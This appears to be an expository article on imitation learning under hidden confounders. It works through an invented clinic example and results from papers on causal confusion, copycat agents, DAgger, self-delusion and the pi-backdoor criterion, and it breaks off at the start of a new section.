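# Learning from human demonstrations and advice when the human acts on hidden information

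## How hidden information enters human decisions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of how people or other competent agents have acted. It is useful when success is hard to quantify. For example, recording a few hundred hours of careful driving is much easier than writing a formula for it. A demonstration is a record of what a person saw and did. The imitator is the program that learns from demonstrations without seeing any score for how they turned out. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the decision-maker observes to an action or to a probability for each available action.

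The usual methods assume that the imitator's data include every variable the expert could see. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, point out that realistic systems rarely satisfy this. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones filming motorway traffic from above. The footage records each car's position and speed but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver behind was watching. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver scores a perfect 1, while an imitator that exactly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour scores 0.5. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example in which a purely visual dataset omits car horns, and no policy based on the recorded inputs scores above 0.5. Both examples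 are constructed, so they show that perfect copying can fail badly, but not how often it does.

Doctors pick up visual and auditory cues from patients that are hard to encode in a dataset. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) conclude that even a treatment rule learned from a large and perfectly executed randomised experiment may do worse than the doctors it was meant to replace. They argue only that this can happen, and how much useful information doctors leave unrecorded is an empirical question.

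### A doctor, a drug and a missing column

Consider an invented clinic (no real drug or trial lies behind the numbers). Half of its patients have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. The drug helps severe patients and slightly harms mild ones:

| Chance of recovery | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The doctor sees how severe each case is and picks the better treatment with probability q. Mistakes are random and equally likely for severe and mild patients. The learner has the clinic's files, which list who got the drug and who recovered but not how severe each case was.

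The standard formal language for such a situation is the structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts. There are background variables, whose values come from outside the model; there are the variables inside the model; there is one function for each inside variable, which fixes its value from other inside variables and the background; and there is a probability distribution over the background. For the clinic, write S = 1 for a severe patient, X = 1 for the drug and Y = 1 for recovery. The functions are then:

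- S ← 1 for half of the patients, 0 for the rest
- X ← S with probability q, and 1 − S otherwise
- Y ← 1 with the chance that the table gives for that S and X

All the randomness comes from the background variables, one each for severity, the doctor's slips, and how the patient's body responds. Their values determine everything else.

A causal diagram of such a model shows only which variables each function takes as inputs. An arrow runs from each input to the variable the function determines, which here gives S → X, S → Y and X → Y. The learner's diagram omits S and marks the hidden common cause with a dashed double-headed arrow between X and Y. Severity is then an unobserved confounder, a variable missing from the learner's data that affects both the human's action and its outcome. It is an ordinary observed variable for the doctor, who sees it. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that whether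 a variable is hidden depends on the observer. For example, a patient's DNA is a hidden variable for a physician without access to it, but not for a colleague who has the test result and uses it.

The diagram contains much less information than the full model. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another. The assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence. The diagram therefore cannot show which treatment is better. If the two columns of the recovery table were swapped, the drug would become the wrong choice for severe patients and the right one for mild patients, but the arrows would not change.

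### Seeing an action and setting it

The question "how well do patients do on the drug?" can have two meanings. It can refer to the patients who in fact received the drug, in which case the answer is the conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = 1), which anyone can calculate from the files. It can also refer to what would happen if somebody gave patients the drug regardless of what the doctor would have chosen, and then the answer is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The operation do(x) is called an intervention. It replaces the function that produced X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Replacing that function with a policy π instead of a constant gives do(π), which represents deploying a learned policy. A randomised trial carries out an intervention physically, since a coin flip determines the treatment instead of the doctor.

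With q = 0.9, a thousand patients would on average fill the files like this:

| | Got the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| Mild (500) | 50 | 35 | 450 | 360 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 260 | 500 | 375 |

The learner has only the bottom row, which shows that 260 of the 500 treated patients recovered (0.52), compared with 375 of the 500 untreated patients (0.75). On these figures, the drug appears to do serious harm.

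Now set the action from outside. If everyone gets the drug, half the patients recover at a rate of 0.5 and half at 0.7, which makes 0.60 overall. If no one gets it, the rates are 0.3 and 0.8, which makes 0.55. Giving everyone the drug is better than giving it to no one, and a learner that trusted the raw comparison would rank the two actions the wrong way round. The reason is visible in the formulas, where s runs over severe and mild:

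P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, s) · P(s | x)

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, s) · P(s)

Both lines use the same recovery chances but different weights. Among patients who got the drug, 90 per cent were severe, compared with 50 per cent in the clinic as a whole, because the doctor gave it mostly to severe patients. The treated group does worse mostly because it was sicker to begin with.

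More files would not reveal the drug's true effect, because a second clinic where the drug really is harmful could produce exactly the same files. In that clinic, severity would make no difference, the doctor would prescribe by tossing a coin, and the drug would lower everyone's chance of recovery from 0.75 to 0.52. Telling the two clinics apart requires something from outside the files: an experiment, a measurement of severity, or an assumption about the causal structure.

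The doctor does better than both blanket rules, with a recovery rate of 0.635 against 0.60 for treating everyone. A doctor who never slipped would reach 0.65. The advantage comes entirely from seeing severity and using it well, and a doctor could see it without using it well. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic in which the hidden variable is age, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment A to patients aged 0.8 and above and treatment B to the rest. Patients on A recover if they are younger than 0.4. Patients on B need to be younger still, by an amount that the example leaves open. If that amount is 0.1, the records show 37.5 per cent of patients on B recovering and none on A, since everyone on A is old. Yet giving A to everyone would cure 40 per cent and giving B to everyone 30 per cent, so the records again rank the treatments in the wrong order. The physician's own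 recovery rate is 30 per cent, worse than giving everyone A, even though every decision used information that the learner lacks. Whether hidden knowledge makes a human worth listening to therefore depends on how the human uses it, which is why the example has to include q.

### Private information and noise

Severity in the invented clinic is private information: the human sees it and acts on it, and the learner's data omit it. The tail light and the car horn belong under the same heading. Other variables are hidden from the human too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, explain the difference with airline tickets. Experts at an airline set profit margins in the knowledge of seasonal patterns and outside events, neither of which is in the dataset. The price that customers pay also moves with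 operating costs, which the experts do not know when they set the margin. The seasons are private information. The costs are noise, which shifts the recorded price without having entered anyone's reasoning. In symbols, the recorded action is

a = π(s, u) + ε

where π is the expert's policy, s is the state that everyone can see, u is the private information and ε is the noise, which averages out to zero.

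Noise with an average of zero washes out with enough data if it affects only the action. In the framework of Shao and colleagues, it also affects the state and can persist from one step to the next. Suppose fuel is expensive for a month. The airline raises prices and bookings fall, so next week's record shows weak bookings beside a price that is still high. An imitator that fits this pattern will wrongly learn that the experts raise prices in response to weak bookings. The doctor's slips in the invented clinic don't confound anything, because they are unrelated to severity and affect the patient only through the treatment.

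The distinction matters because a learner should recover private information, or at least guess at it, but remove noise. In a toy version of the ticket problem, Shao and colleagues found that algorithms that treat the two alike fail to imitate the expert correctly. Both can occur in one task. In an experiment by Tagor and colleagues, a simulated ant robot must find its way through a maze. The expert sees which way the robot's torso is facing and the imitator does not, while a wind that isn't recorded in anyone's data pushes the robot about and disturbs its compass.

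Real cases don't always fit these definitions, though. Shao and colleagues let the noise affect states and actions but not the reward directly, on the grounds that the expert does not respond to it. This is a modelling choice, and other examples in the literature differ. In an inventory problem from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, unrecorded operating errors affect both the manager's orders and the day's profit. People may also respond to something without knowing that they do, or without knowing why it matters. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine gamblers whose choice of slot machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The casino has noticed this pattern, but the gamblers have not. In another of the paper's examples, doctors see which patients are wealthier and prescribe an expensive drug mainly to them, unaware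 that these patients, being better nourished, would have recovered without it. The choice still carries information about the hidden cause, even though the person making it could not have put that information into words.

### Three uses of a human

A learner can use the doctor's past actions, the outcomes of those actions, or the doctor's opinion about the current patient. Each requires different data, and hidden information causes different problems in each.

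Copying requires only the actions and whatever the learner can observe alongside them, but the learner never finds out whether the actions were good. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the reward is missing from the data, no number of demonstrations is enough to determine a candidate policy's expected reward, so a copier has to assume that the demonstrator performs well. Without the severity column, the clinic's demonstrations show a doctor treating half the patients for no visible reason, and a clone that treats half the patients at random achieves a recovery rate of 0.575.

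Learning from recorded outcomes, known as offline reinforcement learning, does not assume that the demonstrator chose well. The learner uses what followed each action to work out which action is best, so in principle a bad doctor's files are as useful as a good one's. Hidden information can directly mislead the learner, because the outcomes seen after an action may differ from those that would follow if the learner set that action itself. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives a commercial example. Ticket prices and ticket sales rise together in the holiday season, so an algorithm that has no data on holidays may conclude that higher prices always sell more tickets.

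Advice is the action the human would take now if left alone, which the agent is told before it acts. Laurendeau and colleagues use the statisticians' term for this action, the natural treatment value. Advice carries information about the current patient because the doctor has just examined them, whereas a demonstration comes from an earlier patient and reveals nothing about how ill the current one is. With q = 0.9, if the doctor intends to prescribe the drug, the agent can infer that this patient is severe with probability 0.9, even though it has no measurement of severity. An agent that always follows the advice gets 0.635, the same as the doctor.

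Advice is also the hardest of the three to obtain. In ordinary records, the intended action is the action taken. When an algorithm or a trial protocol makes the decision, the two can differ, so somebody has to ask for the intention and write it down, which trials seldom do. Laurendeau and colleagues discuss a study of 630 people with chronic lower back pain that assigned treatments at random at two points in time and did not record what the physicians would have recommended. They also worry that advice may not be honest, or at least not careful, because people who know they cannot enforce their choice have little reason to think hard about it. Their answers may become less reliable after the algorithm has contradicted them several times.

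Researchers disagree about what the learner should do when the human acts on hidden information. Some still have the learner imitate the human, but give it either a longer history from which to infer the private information or an expert who corrects it as it acts. Zhang and colleagues, and those who have built on their work, first draw a causal diagram and then restrict the policy to inputs that hidden causes cannot make misleading. To deal with noise, Shao and colleagues use an instrument, a variable that affects the learner's input but is unrelated to the disturbance in the expert's action. Others abandon imitation and have the agent learn from the results of its own interventions. The remaining proposal is to ask for the human's intended action every time and then decide whether to overrule it. Its defenders can cite a result in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) that the best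 ordinary intervention cannot outperform the best counterfactual action, a broader class that includes these rules.

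## Copying the human, with the help of history and correction

Plain imitation doesn't require a score for outcomes, a causal diagram or permission to experiment on patients or in traffic. It can also succeed where trial and error fails. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to reach a goal across a grid of walls or lava, for a maximum reward of 1. After about a million steps, agents that only imitated an expert scored 0.96 with walls and 0.88 with lava, while agents that learned from reward alone scored 0.09 and 0.

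An imitator can still learn from an expert who acts on hidden information, because that information often affects what the imitator observes. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car without the forecast could still infer from its handling that the road is slippery. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point to similar methods that have already succeeded in motion planning, autonomous driving and walking robots, where an expert program with full access to a simulator teaches a learner that sees much less. A longer history and an expert's corrections are both meant to help the imitator detect the effects of what it cannot see.

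### What a perfect clone learns

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. Each moment of a demonstration becomes a training example, with the learner's observation o as the input and the expert's action a as the target output. Training adjusts the policy π(a | o) to minimise the average of −log π(a | o), which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy.

If the expert also used something that o omits, even perfect cloning yields only an average, as Weihs and colleagues prove:

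π_clone(o) = E[π_expert(s) | o]

Here s is the full state the expert sees. The clone takes each action as often as the expert does across all situations that look alike to the clone.

In the invented clinic, all patients look alike to the clone. The doctor prescribes the drug to half of them, so a clone that prescribes it with probability p has an average loss of −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. The clone therefore prescribes the drug at random to half the patients, and its recovery rate is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.575, compared with the doctor's 0.635.

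The clone's recovery rate doesn't depend on the doctor's skill. A doctor who picks the better treatment with probability q achieves a recovery rate of 0.5 + 0.15q. But because severe and mild patients are equally common, half the patients in the files are on the drug whatever q is. The clone therefore always does exactly as well as a doctor who guesses (q = 0.5). This is worse than giving everyone the drug (0.60), and the clone cannot detect this.

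Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the clone's the imitation gap, and it can reduce performance far more than it does in the clinic. In their Poisoned Doors task, the first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must find by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately. The clone doesn't know which door that is, so it learns to open one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors, its average reward is −0.67, while an agent that ignored the expert and worked out the code would get 1.

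In a simpler task, a clone can also miss good behaviour that its own inputs would allow. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a few steps ahead. It should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so the clone averages "left" and "right" and wanders at random until an end comes into view. The expert never needs to search, so the demonstrations contain no searching to copy. Similarly, a doctor who can see severity at a glance would never order a blood test for it, so neither would a clone of that doctor.

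ADVISOR, the remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines imitation with learning from reward, and so gives up part of what made imitation attractive. During training, a second policy, which learns only by imitation, tries to reproduce the expert's action from the learner's inputs. The learner imitates the expert where this second policy succeeds and learns from reward where it fails. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d measures how far the second policy is from the expert and α sets how fast the weight falls as d grows. ADVISOR scored 1, the maximum, on Poisoned Doors, compared with −0.59 for imitation alone. In a realistic simulation where agents had to navigate indoors to a given point, it succeeded in 88.2 per cent of attempts, against 76.7 for imitation alone and 79.0 for reward alone. When the agents had to find an object instead, reward alone did slightly better in the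 end, at 31.6 per cent against ADVISOR's 29.9.

### When more inputs make the copy worse

Giving the clone more inputs to narrow the gap without a reward can make the clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving programs. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both programs predict the driver's recorded actions well, but the one with the dashboard in its images drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

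The mistake, called causal misidentification or causal confusion, does not depend on private information. The pedestrian who made the driver brake is visible to both programs. The light is a nuisance variable, one that is correlated with the expert's action but does not cause it. It comes on when the driver brakes, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. Once the program is driving, the light comes on only if the program has already braked, so it is useless for deciding when to start braking.

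De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. They also reprint results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V, where one version of a driving program saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

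| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The spread around the collision figures is nearly as large as the figures themselves, so the distance is better evidence. The first row is the most worrying for anyone building such a system, because clones are usually judged by how well they predict unseen demonstrations, and here the worse driver scores better on that test.

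*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a remedy with two stages. Each of the n input variables may or may not be a true cause of the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. In the first stage, a single network learns to imitate the expert under all of these sets, with a random selection of inputs blanked out in each training example. In the second stage, the learner finds the right set by intervention. It can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or it can try the candidates and see which collects the most reward. In the two control tasks, trying the candidates identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In the Atari games, only this reward-based version worked. The method requires causes and nuisances to be separate input variables. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023)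 avoids expert queries by intervening on the starting state to identify the misleading features, which it then masks.

The nuisance variable that matters most in practice is the expert's own previous action. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light that then turns green. The driver's recorded actions are brake, brake, brake, and then throttle until the end. A program that repeats the driver's last action gets everything right except the first throttle, but when it drives the car itself, it never sets off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the previous action is easy to recover from the inputs. Two consecutive video frames are enough to recover it, because the movement between them shows what the driver was doing.

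To test this, they cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, giving the clones two consecutive observations. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The clones were more predictable than their experts in all six tasks. The prediction error was about a third of the expert's for the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, and less than 3 per cent of the expert's for the humanoid. The more predictable a clone was, the less reward it tended to collect, and some of the half-cheetah clones never started to move.

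Wen and colleagues' solution needs only recordings. The policy first compresses its inputs into a short internal summary. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the summary and the correct current action, while training changes the summary to make that prediction fail. Because the second network already has the current action, the summary can keep whatever the two actions have in common and loses only what would help the policy copy the past. This improved performance across their tasks. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner needs to interact with the environment to be sure of avoiding the problem, so they doubt that such results would carry over to real-world tasks.

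### Correction on the learner's own attempts

The best-known form of such interaction is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. The learner first clones the demonstrations and then acts by itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. These answers are added to the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats.

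DAgger corrects the errors a clone makes in unfamiliar situations. A clone that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the verge, where the expert never drove and the demonstrations offer no guidance, so it makes a bigger mistake. The expert's corrections teach it what to do there. They also break misleading correlations, since a driver who reviews the dashboard program's failures will repeatedly answer "brake" in situations where the brake light is off. However, in de Haan and colleagues' tests, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the simpler control task and tens of thousands on the harder one to match what their own method achieved with far fewer.

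Correction does not fix averaging. Suppose the doctor in the invented clinic reviews every new patient that the clone sees and states the right prescription. About half the answers are "drug" and half are "no drug", and nothing in the clone's inputs distinguishes the two groups. After any number of corrections, the clone still prescribes at random and scores 0.575. In Weihs and colleagues' comparison, DAgger failed on Poisoned Doors, as did every other method without their adaptive weighting.

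It also needs an expert who is available, can see the hidden variable when questioned, and can safely be put in the situation. De Haan and colleagues point out that nobody would want to put a human driver in the dangerous positions that a half-trained program gets into.

### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

An ideal learner with unlimited data would not be misled by a brake light if the recordings covered every situation it could meet. But even an ideal learner makes another error when it uses history to infer what the expert knew. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion.

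The example has two closed doors (boxes in the original), one with a prize behind it and the other with a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right door. A model learns from many recordings that show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert had been told.

As a predictor, the model is flawless. Before the expert moves, it gives each door a probability of one half. When the expert opens door 1, the model infers that the prize must be there, because an expert would not have opened door 1 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, with θ for the prize's location and a for the chosen door:

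P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to act in the expert's place. The prize's location is hidden from it, so it picks a door at random, say door 1. If it then adds this choice to its history and applies the same formula, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being behind door 1. It would have done the same for door 2 if it had picked that door. The correct probability is still one half for each door, since a random pick carries no information about where the prize is.

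The formula is right for the expert's choices, which depended on θ, and wrong for the model's own choices, which did not. The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Under do(a = 1), the function that made the choice depend on the prize's location is gone, so the term for how likely the expert was to choose door 1 drops out:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

An agent can still learn from what it sees after acting, though not from the fact that it took the action. If it opens door 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is behind door 2.

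The error builds up over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A learner that treats its own pulls as the expert's tends to repeat them. In one run shown in the paper, it settled on arm 3 within a few rounds and kept pulling it through a long string of failures, although arm 1 was the best.

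The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other single arm. If the learner misreads its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best one by 6. A failure divides those odds by only 3, so every failed pull doubles them. A learner that treats its pulls as interventions updates only on the payouts, so each failure divides the odds by 3. In the printed runs, this learner explored and then mostly settled on the right arm.

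The clinic example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose the disease comes back in attacks, each patient's severity never changes, and the doctor decides afresh at every attack. The clone now sees each patient's past treatments and recoveries, but only as information, not as a score to improve. It withholds the drug from a patient three times, and the patient fails to recover each time. Untreated severe patients fail to recover with probability 0.7 and untreated mild ones with probability 0.2, so the correct probability that this patient is severe is 0.98. A clone that treats its own decisions as the doctor's also counts them as evidence that the patient is mild, because the doctor withholds the drug from only one severe patient in ten but from nine mild patients in ten. It therefore puts the probability that the patient is severe at 0.06. At the next attack, it gives the drug with probability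 0.14, whereas a clone that reasoned correctly would give it with probability 0.88.

Language models face the same problem, because they predict what a person would write next and then add their own words to the history. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, hears from the customer that it is tacos, agrees, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The person whose writing the model learned from might have known the menu, and the model treats its own sentence as if it came from such a person, even though it didn't know the menu itself. According to the paper, this error should be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and large when it leaves them open.

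Correction helps here. In the training scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the agent assigns a probability to each possible expert action, then acts, and its own action goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the less probability the agent gave that action, the more it is penalized. The agent learns what an expert does after histories that the agent produced, so it stops treating its own past actions as evidence. The procedure is close to DAgger, but the reason for it differs. DAgger's benefit shrinks as predictions improve if the learner lacks only practice in unfamiliar situations, but a learner that lacks the expert's information remains biased however large the network and however many the recordings.

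The scheme cannot run on recordings alone. If the agent opens door 2 where the recorded expert opened door 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with door 2 is no substitute, because the expert in it chose door 2 knowing the prize was there.

### Working out a context that stays fixed

Two papers from 2022 show how much a learner can recover if it avoids self-delusion and the hidden information stays the same throughout an episode. Examples of such information are which arm is better, whether the road is icy and how ill a returning patient is.

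Swamy and colleagues compared learners that train only on the expert's recordings with learners that act during training. They used the five-armed machine again, varying how often the expert errs and how often the feedback after a pull is wrong. Each learner had the full history, and the comparison measured whether it still made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs. The learner that treated its own actions as interventions matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. The learner that treated its past actions as the expert's matched the expert at some settings but failed completely at others, where it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right one time in five. For this learner, a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. A more careless expert was easier to copy. This fits the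 arithmetic above, because if the expert often pulls the wrong arm, a pull misread as the expert's is weaker evidence and the feedback can outweigh it.

Swamy and colleagues' main theorem bounds the average difference in reward between expert and learner over a very long episode. For a learner that trains on its own attempts, the bound depends on the errors it still makes late in the episode, multiplied by how much reward the expert would lose in recovering from a mistake. If this learner eventually identifies the context, the difference vanishes. For a learner that trains only on recordings, the bound depends on the sum of all its errors, including those it made before it could have known better, and they prove that in some problems these early errors do keep lowering its reward. The result applies only if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable, and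 neither condition holds for a patient who dies at the first attack.

They also tested simulated running robots that had to hit a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the plain clone the last five steps of history made it worse. The same history did not hurt a DAgger learner, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better than a DAgger learner without history. Each average comes from only four runs.

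Vuorio and colleagues ask whether a learner can get the same benefit without querying an expert. The learner first explores the environment and trains a network to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. Because the exploring policy can't see the hidden variable, its actions carry no extra information about that variable, and the network can learn only from their effects. The learner then uses the network to add an estimate of the hidden variable to each of the expert's recordings, and clones the expert with that estimate as an additional input. When deployed, it alternates between updating the estimate and acting on it.

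They tried this on three simulated tasks. In a moon-landing game, the hidden variable determined whether two of the engine controls were swapped. A half-cheetah had to run at a speed that only the expert knew, and a four-legged robot had to reach a goal using only noisy hints about it. In all three, a plain clone with memory did much worse than an otherwise identical clone that saw the hidden variable during training. The new method matched DAgger in two of the tasks and came close in the third without querying the expert, but it needed unrestricted access to the environment, which a clinic could hardly allow.

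They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, which *Shaking the foundations* had left as an open problem. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and every combination of situation and action must keep recurring in each one. A learner can then work out separately for each recording how the environment behaved and what the expert did, and imitate the experts whose environments respond like its own. In the clinic, the doctor would need to have tried both options many times on every returning patient. The doctor's random slips would ensure that, but a doctor who never slipped would not provide the necessary data.

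More recent theory has relaxed the assumption that the hidden information stays fixed. In the framework that Shao and colleagues published in 2025, the expert's private information u can change from step to step, and the imitator aims for

π_h(h) = E[π_expert(s, u) | h]

where h is everything the imitator has seen so far. This is the averaging result again, with the whole history in place of a single observation. A better history narrows the range of situations over which the clone has to average, and the gap closes only if the history determines u.

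Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider an imitator that has noisy measurements of what the expert knew, such as vital signs that reflect a patient's true condition imperfectly. They defend ordinary cloning when nothing changes between training and use, because the measurements then help. If the policy moves to a hospital whose devices are calibrated differently, the clone can be biased, and more data does not remove the bias. They propose instead choosing, for each observed state, the action the expert would take most often across the whole population if someone set that state from outside. This protects the policy against changes in the measuring devices, but partly because the policy no longer relies on an estimate of the individual patient's condition. In the invented clinic, where the doctor would treat exactly half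 the patients, treating and not treating would tie, so the method would give no basis for choosing between them.

Most of the experiments in these papers use toy problems, games and simulated robots, often with a hidden variable that the researchers added. Bo and Ghassami's test on partly simulated hospital records is closer to practice. The mathematics of self-delusion applies to networks of any size, but we can't tell from these experiments how often self-delusion affects the robot policies and language-model agents of 2026, which are much larger and have richer inputs from which to infer what the human knew.

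### Hidden variables that leave no trace

History helps because it contains evidence about a hidden variable that still matters. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true on a real road, where the car has to handle many hidden conditions and each may last only a short stretch. History can still help if a condition lasts long enough to affect the car's handling before the important decision. But Swamy and colleagues note that if the condition changes at every step and affects only that step, the learner has no evidence with which to refine its estimate.

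The original clinic, where every patient is new, is a case of this kind. Severity varies independently between patients, and the clone has no symptom, test result or record of an earlier attack to use before it decides. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, the history h is independent of the current u, so conditioning on h doesn't change the average over u. After ten thousand patients, the probability that the next one is severe is still one half. The clone's recovery rate will still be 0.575 even if it correctly treats its own actions as interventions, stores every past case and receives the doctor's correction after each decision.

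## Choosing the imitator's inputs with a causal diagram

The causal diagram shows, before any training, that a clone of the clinic's doctor may fall short, because severity affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery but is missing from the files. Zhang and colleagues make this check the first step of imitation. The designer draws the diagram, including the variables that the imitator cannot see, and uses it to decide whether any policy is certain to match the expert. If there is one, the diagram also shows which inputs to clone from, and some recorded variables may have to be left out. De Haan and colleagues looked for misleading inputs by experiment, whereas here the designer finds them by reading the diagram.

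### When a policy can match the expert

Let X be the action and Y the reward, which the imitator never sees. Given a diagram, the expert's performance is imitable if the recorded data determine a policy π such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of rewards when the imitator acts, and the right side is the distribution when the expert acts. The equation has to hold in every model because the imitator can't tell which of them is the true one. It requires only equality, so an imitator that exactly matches a poor doctor counts as a success.

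The test for imitability is the π-backdoor criterion. Start by deleting the arrows that leave X, which removes the action's own effect on the reward. Any path that still connects X and Y, whichever way its arrows point, could make the expert's action and the reward related without one causing the other. A set of inputs Z passes the test if the imitator can observe everything in Z before acting and Z blocks all of these paths. There are two rules for blocking:

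- If M is a link in a chain (→ M →) or a common cause (← M →), including M in Z blocks the path.
- If two arrows meet at M (→ M ←), M is a collider. It blocks the path by itself, and including M, or anything that M affects, removes the block.

If Z passes, the imitator matches the expert by cloning from those inputs alone, with π(x | z) = P(x | z).

In the invented clinic, deleting the arrow from the drug (X) to recovery (Y) leaves the path X ← S → Y, where S is severity. Only severity could block this path, and it is not in the files, so no set of inputs passes the test.

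In a second version of the clinic, a laboratory measures severity and the files record it, but the doctor never reads the result. The doctor judges by the patient's appearance, which indicates severity correctly with probability 0.9, has no effect of its own on recovery, and is missing from the files. The path is now X ← appearance ← S → Y, and conditioning on severity blocks it. A clone that takes severity as its input treats 90 per cent of severe patients and 10 per cent of mild ones, so it matches the doctor's recovery rate of 0.635 without seeing the patient's appearance. It also copies the doctor's mistakes, whereas a policy that treated all severe patients and no mild ones would reach 0.65.

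The car-horn example in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* works in the same way. If the cameras cover the cars in front, behind and to the side, the imitator can infer from the images whether a horn is sounding and match the driver perfectly. The imitator fails only if the side view is missing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the criterion is complete (both sufficient and necessary). If some set of inputs meets it, cloning the expert from those inputs matches the expert's performance in every model that fits the diagram. If no set does, no method of deriving a policy from the recorded data matches the expert in all of them. A policy can still match the expert in some of these models. For example, a doctor who picks the better treatment with probability 0.6 achieves a recovery rate of 0.59, and so does a policy that treats a random 80 per cent of patients.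 But the imitator could not infer the 80 per cent figure from a record of the doctor's actions.

The criterion also implies that ordinary behavioural cloning from the expert's own inputs is certain to work if the imitator sees all of those inputs and no hidden cause affects both the action and another variable in the diagram.

A recorded variable can do harm if it is a collider. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of their motorway example in which the footage also shows whether the car on the left is braking. Both drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage misses. The weather, also unrecorded, affects both the left car's braking and the reward. This gives the path

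X ← tail light → left car's braking ← weather → Y

The left car's braking blocks this path as long as the clone ignores that braking. The driver's own speed was unrelated to the weather, but a clone that uses the left car's braking as an input adjusts its speed along with that car. The clone's speed then becomes related to the weather, which changes the distribution of rewards.

Zhang and colleagues measured the total difference between the imitator's and the expert's reward probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. The difference was 0.0018 for a clone that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car's braking. They had altered the motorway data to fit their diagram, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real recordings contain variables that worsen imitation.

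### Using the numbers in the expert's data

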